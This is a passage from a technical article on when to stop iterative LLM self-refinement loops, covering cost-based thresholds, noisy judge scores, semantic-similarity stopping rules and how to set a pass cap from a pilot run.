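The rule also changes how to calculate the expected gain, because a discarded rewrite counts as zero. If half of all rewrites raise the score by 0.10 and half lower it by 0.30, the average rewrite scores 0.10 below its draft. But the loop discards the rewrites that lower the score, so the expected gain is 0.05, worth 5 cents at β = $1.

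### A worked example

Suppose a pass costs $0.01 and is expected to close 30% of the distance to a full score, a gain of 0.3(1 − x). The loop should stop once 0.3β(1 − x) is no more than c, which happens at

x = 1 − c / (0.3β)

The threshold is about 0.67 if a perfect draft is worth $0.10 and about 0.97 if it is worth $1. If a perfect draft is worth less than about $0.03, no pass is worth its cost, even for a draft that scores 0.

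The table follows a draft that starts at 0.40 and improves by exactly the expected amount each time.

| Passes run | Score | Expected gain from the next pass | Value at β = $0.10 | Value at β = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.180 | 1.8 cents | 18.0 cents |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.126 | 1.3 cents | 12.6 cents |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.088 | 0.9 cents | 8.8 cents |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.062 | 0.6 cents | 6.2 cents |
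| 8 | 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.1 cents | 1.04 cents |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.1 cents | 0.7 cents |

The low-value task should stop after two passes and the high-value task after nine, even though the model, prompts and curve are the same for both. A claim that refinement is worthwhile for three passes therefore means little unless it specifies the value of the result.

Errors in the estimated gain change the threshold most when the result is worth little. If a pass actually closes 20% of the distance, the threshold drops from 0.97 to 0.95 for the $1 task and from 0.67 to 0.50 for the 10-cent task.

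The cost c can also include waiting time. A pass on the 2,000-token report priced earlier cost about 15 cents and took about 50 seconds. If someone paid $60 an hour waits for it, those seconds cost another 83 cents. When each pass costs more than the last, as in a loop that sends the full history, the same test works with each pass's own cost in place of c, and the threshold falls with each pass.

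### The test on code

Hammar and colleagues fit their curves to data from 50 tasks in EffiBench, a benchmark for efficient code, running each task through ten passes. The evaluator was a program that gave 0 to code that failed its tests and scored passing code higher the less time and memory it used. They tested three small, inexpensive models. At March 2026 prices, a pass cost about $0.01 with Claude Haiku 4.5, $0.005 with GPT Codex Mini 5.1 and $0.0025 with Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1. Most of the improvement came in the first three to four passes, while the cost rose almost linearly.

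They then compared the calculated threshold with fixed caps of one to six passes and with an adaptive method that learns as it runs which of eleven thresholds works best. The comparison used 50 other tasks from the benchmark, three models and four values of β. The calculated threshold gave the highest value, after subtracting costs, in all 12 combinations of model and β. The best fixed cap varied with β, from low when quality was worth little to high when it was worth a lot. The adaptive method also adjusted to β.

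The threshold rule won every comparison partly because of the fixed caps it was compared with. The lowest β was $0.01, the cost of one pass with Haiku. No pass can pay for itself at that value, so the best policy is to return the first draft, but every fixed cap in the comparison ran at least one pass. At the high end of the range, the threshold rule could run up to ten passes, while the fixed caps allowed at most six. A developer who knew β and chose a cap to suit it would have lost less than one who used the same cap for every β.

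The threshold also doesn't account for how long a task has been stuck. A program that still fails its tests after eight passes has the same score, 0, as one that has failed once, so the rule predicts the same gain for both. But in the earlier example of mixed difficulty, the average chance of repair falls from 20% on the first pass to about 10% on the fifth and 9% on the sixth. If a pass costs 1 cent and a successful repair is worth 10 cents, a pass needs a 10% chance of success to break even. A loop that counted failures would therefore stop after five passes, while one that used only the score would continue to the cap.

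Similar reasoning applies to independent samples. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, used scores from a separate reward model to determine after each new answer whether to generate another. This method performed as well as generating a fixed number of answers, but needed 15% to 35% fewer on average.

### When the score is wrong

EffiBench scores come from running the code. If a model scores the drafts instead, keep-best favours overrated drafts, because a draft can get the highest score by being good or through a scoring error in its favour.

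Suppose a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current draft, and the evaluator's comparison of the two is typically off by 5 points in either direction. About one such rewrite in six will look better and replace the draft. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the average error in those cases, which comes to 1.53 times the typical error, or 7.6 points. The accepted rewrite therefore appears to gain 2.6 points on average when it has lost 5.

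Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores higher on a small set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 questions it never used. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-question loop's score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 0.6. Over whole runs, stricter tests for accepting a rewrite did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. These loops selected instructions rather than drafts, but picking the highest of several noisy scores has the same effect on either.

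Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested keep-best on drafts directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned images of tables into web-page code. It then scored its work out of 100, listed the errors and rewrote the code, seven times in all. A program outside the loop compared every draft with the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. The table below shows the average change in that score from the first draft.

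| Draft returned | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Last rewrite | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Highest score from the model | −0.018 to −0.006 | +0.005 to +0.007 |
| First draft in which the model found no errors | −0.016 | +0.006 |
| Best draft, chosen with the correct table | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Both sets contained drafts better than the first, but on the financial tables the model chose drafts that were worse than the first on average. The results are ranges because the model gave equal scores to 49% of the pairs of different drafts of the same financial table, and the outcome depended on which tied draft the program kept. Keeping the earlier draft did the least harm, since quality tended to fall with each rewrite. Judges from other companies also chose drafts that were worse on average than the first, though Kim tested them on fewer tables.

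Requiring a rewrite to beat the draft by a clear margin did not fix the rule. On the financial tables, margins of up to 40 points still lowered quality, and no rewrite met a margin of 60 or more. On the mixed documents, a margin of 20 raised quality by 0.012, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

Some of the damage came from a difference in formatting style. The reference tables put section labels in an ordinary cell, and the model kept changing them into headings that span the whole row. A person might not mind, but the change would matter to a developer whose software expects the original layout. Such cases are hidden in the average. On the mixed documents, the mean barely changed even though 26% of tables got worse and 21% got better.

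An unreliable score can push an overrated draft over the threshold and end the run too soon. Unreliable scores can also inflate the gains in the fitting data, which makes later passes look more useful than they are. Rewording the evaluator's instructions may not help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, four rounds of tighter definitions and added checks brought no progress. The only gain came from making the evaluator write its reasons before its score.

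### Stopping when the evaluator approves

The simplest rule, which needs no β or fitted curve, is to end the loop when the evaluator has nothing more to correct. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, tested it by having DeepSeek V4 Flash review its own answers up to twice, with no outside check. On reasoning questions from Big-Bench Hard, the model approved 82% to 88% of answers before reaching the limit and used about 2.1 calls per question on average, but its accuracy was no higher than with a single call.

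They also recorded whether the first review was right, on 500 questions:

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model approved it | 68% | 16% |
| Model proposed a change | 6% | 10% |

Yu and colleagues report that the evaluator's verdict was correct 78% of the time and call the signal calibrated. But an evaluator that approved everything would have been correct 74% of the time, because 74% of the answers were right. This one approved 16 of every 26 wrong answers, and the answers it approved were right 81% of the time, only 7 percentage points more than answers overall.

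Approval appeared to limit the harm from unnecessary rewrites. The loop that could stop on approval scored 74.0%, and a loop forced to run both reviews scored 71.2%, though the difference could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, the loop with approval raised accuracy from 26.2% to 40.4%. The starting score is suspiciously low for a 2026 model, since Gemini 1.5 Flash started above 50% on problems from the same collection. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fixing formatting.

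A numerical version of the rule failed. Yu and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence and stopped the loop once that confidence reached a set threshold. The model reported at least 60% confidence in its first answer on all 100 questions, and every threshold they tried, up to 90%, ended the loop before any review.

It is safer to have a program approve the output. *WinSyn* (2026), a system that generates test questions about company documents, has a model write the criticism but uses a fixed validator to decide whether the result passes. Each stage ends when the result passes or the stage reaches its own cap.

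### Stopping when the score or the meaning stops changing

Another common rule is to end the loop when the last pass brought little or no gain. This can lead to the opposite decision from the optimal threshold rule. If a rewrite fails and the program keeps the old draft, the score is unchanged, so the program tries again under the threshold rule but stops under the small-gain rule. Stopping is right if the task is too hard for the model, but if the rewrite failed through bad luck, another attempt is worth as much as the last one was. Waiting for two failures in a row is a reasonable compromise, and it also protects against a noisy score.

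Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, looks for changes in meaning instead. A small local program turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between consecutive drafts is

d = 1 − (cosine of the angle between the two lists)

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. After each draft, the full system checks four conditions in order and stops at the first that holds:

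1. The critic has approved the draft.
2. The last two distances were both below 0.06.
3. The quality score did not rise.
4. The loop has produced six drafts.

One question in the experiment was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The reference answer is no. The drafts grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and 162. The distances between consecutive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the system stopped at the fourth draft. The quality scores were 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62, so the third draft scored slightly higher than the one returned.

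Shrivastava used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as writer, critic and judge, and generated all six drafts for each question before applying any stopping rule. The results below cover 60 questions that each require combining facts from several passages. Changes are relative to always writing six drafts, which scored 0.670.

| Rule | Drafts written | Tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
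| Always three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Change in meaning only | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval only | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| All four conditions | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Highest-scoring draft, found afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping when the meaning of the draft no longer changed saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss. A fixed cap of three drafts saved more, and the first draft was at least as good as any later one, so these questions hardly needed a loop. The full system stopped earliest of the adaptive rules but used more than twice as many tokens as running to the cap, because a judge scored every draft. The critic never approved a draft, whereas a model given Yu and colleagues' prompts approved more than four in five answers, so the wording of the review prompt can determine whether an approval rule ever stops the loop.

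The last row suggests that a much better draft was usually available, and Shrivastava treats finding it as the main open problem. But the same judge picked the best draft and measured the gain, which inflates the measured gain (the winner's curse). If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores typically erred by 0.09, picking the highest-scoring draft would show a gain of about 0.115 from errors alone.

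An earlier version of the project claimed that the loop is a contraction, an operation that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating a contraction always leads to the same end point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that a language model's rewrites behave this way, and the same request can produce different text each time. The loop is still proven to end, because the limit of six drafts applies regardless of the other conditions. The distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of the runs. A stable draft can also be wrong, like the abstracts that settled while an error stayed in place.

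### Choosing the next prompt instead of stopping

A loop can also respond to shrinking gains by changing its instructions. Ishikawa, Loyola and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB*, treat each refinement prompt as one arm of a bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. They assume that a prompt's reward shrinks each time the loop uses it:

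reward = μ · e^(−fn)

Here μ is the prompt's initial reward, f is the rate at which that reward decays, and n is the number of times the loop has used the prompt. The program estimates μ and f from the rewards so far, then picks the prompt with the best prospects, giving some preference to prompts it has little data on.

With a limit of five iterations, this method raised GPT-3.5's score on school arithmetic from 18.7% for a single call to 79.0%, compared with 68.7% for Self-Refine. With GPT-4o, Self-Refine scored slightly higher, at 91.3% against 90.0%. GPT-3.5's single-call score is far below the 75.9% that Huang and colleagues measured on the same benchmark in 2023, so the first prompt or the marking probably lowered it. The arithmetic reward also appears to have been based on matching the known answer, which would make it an oracle label. The method selects prompts but doesn't weigh the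 benefit of another pass against its cost, and Ishikawa and colleagues name the cost of the extra calls as a limitation.

### Setting a cap from a pilot run

None of these rules works without knowing how a particular loop behaves on a particular kind of task. A pilot run can measure that.

1. **Record every pass.** Run a sample of real tasks well beyond the expected cap, ignore the evaluator's wish to stop, and save each draft with its score, verdict, tokens and time. The developer can then apply any stopping rule to the saved drafts, as Shrivastava did, so that every rule faces the same text. Separate runs are harder to compare. Single calls to the same model on the same 100 questions scored 74% in one of Yu and colleagues' sessions and 81% in another. Replay is only approximate for a rule that changes which draft the optimizer sees next.

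2. **Score the drafts with a check kept outside the loop.** Hidden tests, known answers or human marks can serve, provided that neither role in the loop sees them. Hu and Tang found that 64 questions reserved for this purpose removed the average overstatement in a loop's reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so gains of a few points need several hundred.

3. **Count the answers made worse.** In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three pairs of small models, each a writer and a critic, revise their answers four times before a vote. The first pass repaired 6.5% of all answers and broke 3.2%. After four passes the totals were 7.8% and 4.1%. The last three passes took three quarters of the refinement calls and added 0.4 points. The average also hid a split between tasks, since extra passes helped on yes-or-no reading questions and hurt on harder reasoning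 puzzles. Mixed workloads may need a separate cap for each kind of task.

4. **Price the passes.** Multiply each pass's net gain by the value of a right answer and compare the result with the cost of the pass.

5. **Check the choice on fresh tasks.** A cap that looks best on the pilot has benefited from luck too, which is why Hammar and colleagues fitted their thresholds on 50 tasks and tested them on 50 others.

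The table shows a hypothetical pilot of 100 tasks. Sixty outputs are correct before any refinement, and each pass costs 15 cents per task.

| Pass | Repaired | Broken | Right afterwards | Gain per task if a right answer is worth $2 | If it is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 70 | 20 cents | 50 cents |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 75 | 10 cents | 25 cents |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 77 | 4 cents | 10 cents |
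| 4 | 2 | 3 | 76 | −2 cents | −5 cents |

At $2 per repaired answer, the cap should be one pass, and at $5 it should be two. If a reliable check let the loop keep its right answers, a third pass might also pay for itself at $5, because four repairs are worth 20 cents per task. Their actual value would be lower, since some late repairs only restore answers that an earlier pass broke.

A hundred tasks are too few to tell whether the second pass is worth its cost. At $5, it needs a net gain of more than three answers to break even, and the measured gain of five could easily have been two or eight by chance. The first pass is much more likely to be worth its cost.

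The pilot also has to run long enough for the gains to fall below the cost of another pass. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) reports that the success rate on planning problems rose from 81.7% to 85.2%, 88.3% and 90.8% over three passes. Each pass fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If that rate held, a fourth pass would add about two points, so a pilot that ended at three would give little indication of where to stop. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, however, the benefit of a model revising its own answers levelled off at once, and a pilot with that result should lead to a cap of zero.

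A loop with a good stopping rule still needs a pass cap, because the evaluator may never approve an output, scores may stay below the threshold, and a hard task may use up passes that had little chance of helping. The developer should set the cap at the point where more passes on the pilot's unfinished tasks no longer improved the output enough to justify running them, and the program should log each run that reaches the cap. If the share of runs reaching the cap rises after launch, the tasks or the model have probably changed since the pilot, and the developer needs to measure again how much each pass helps.
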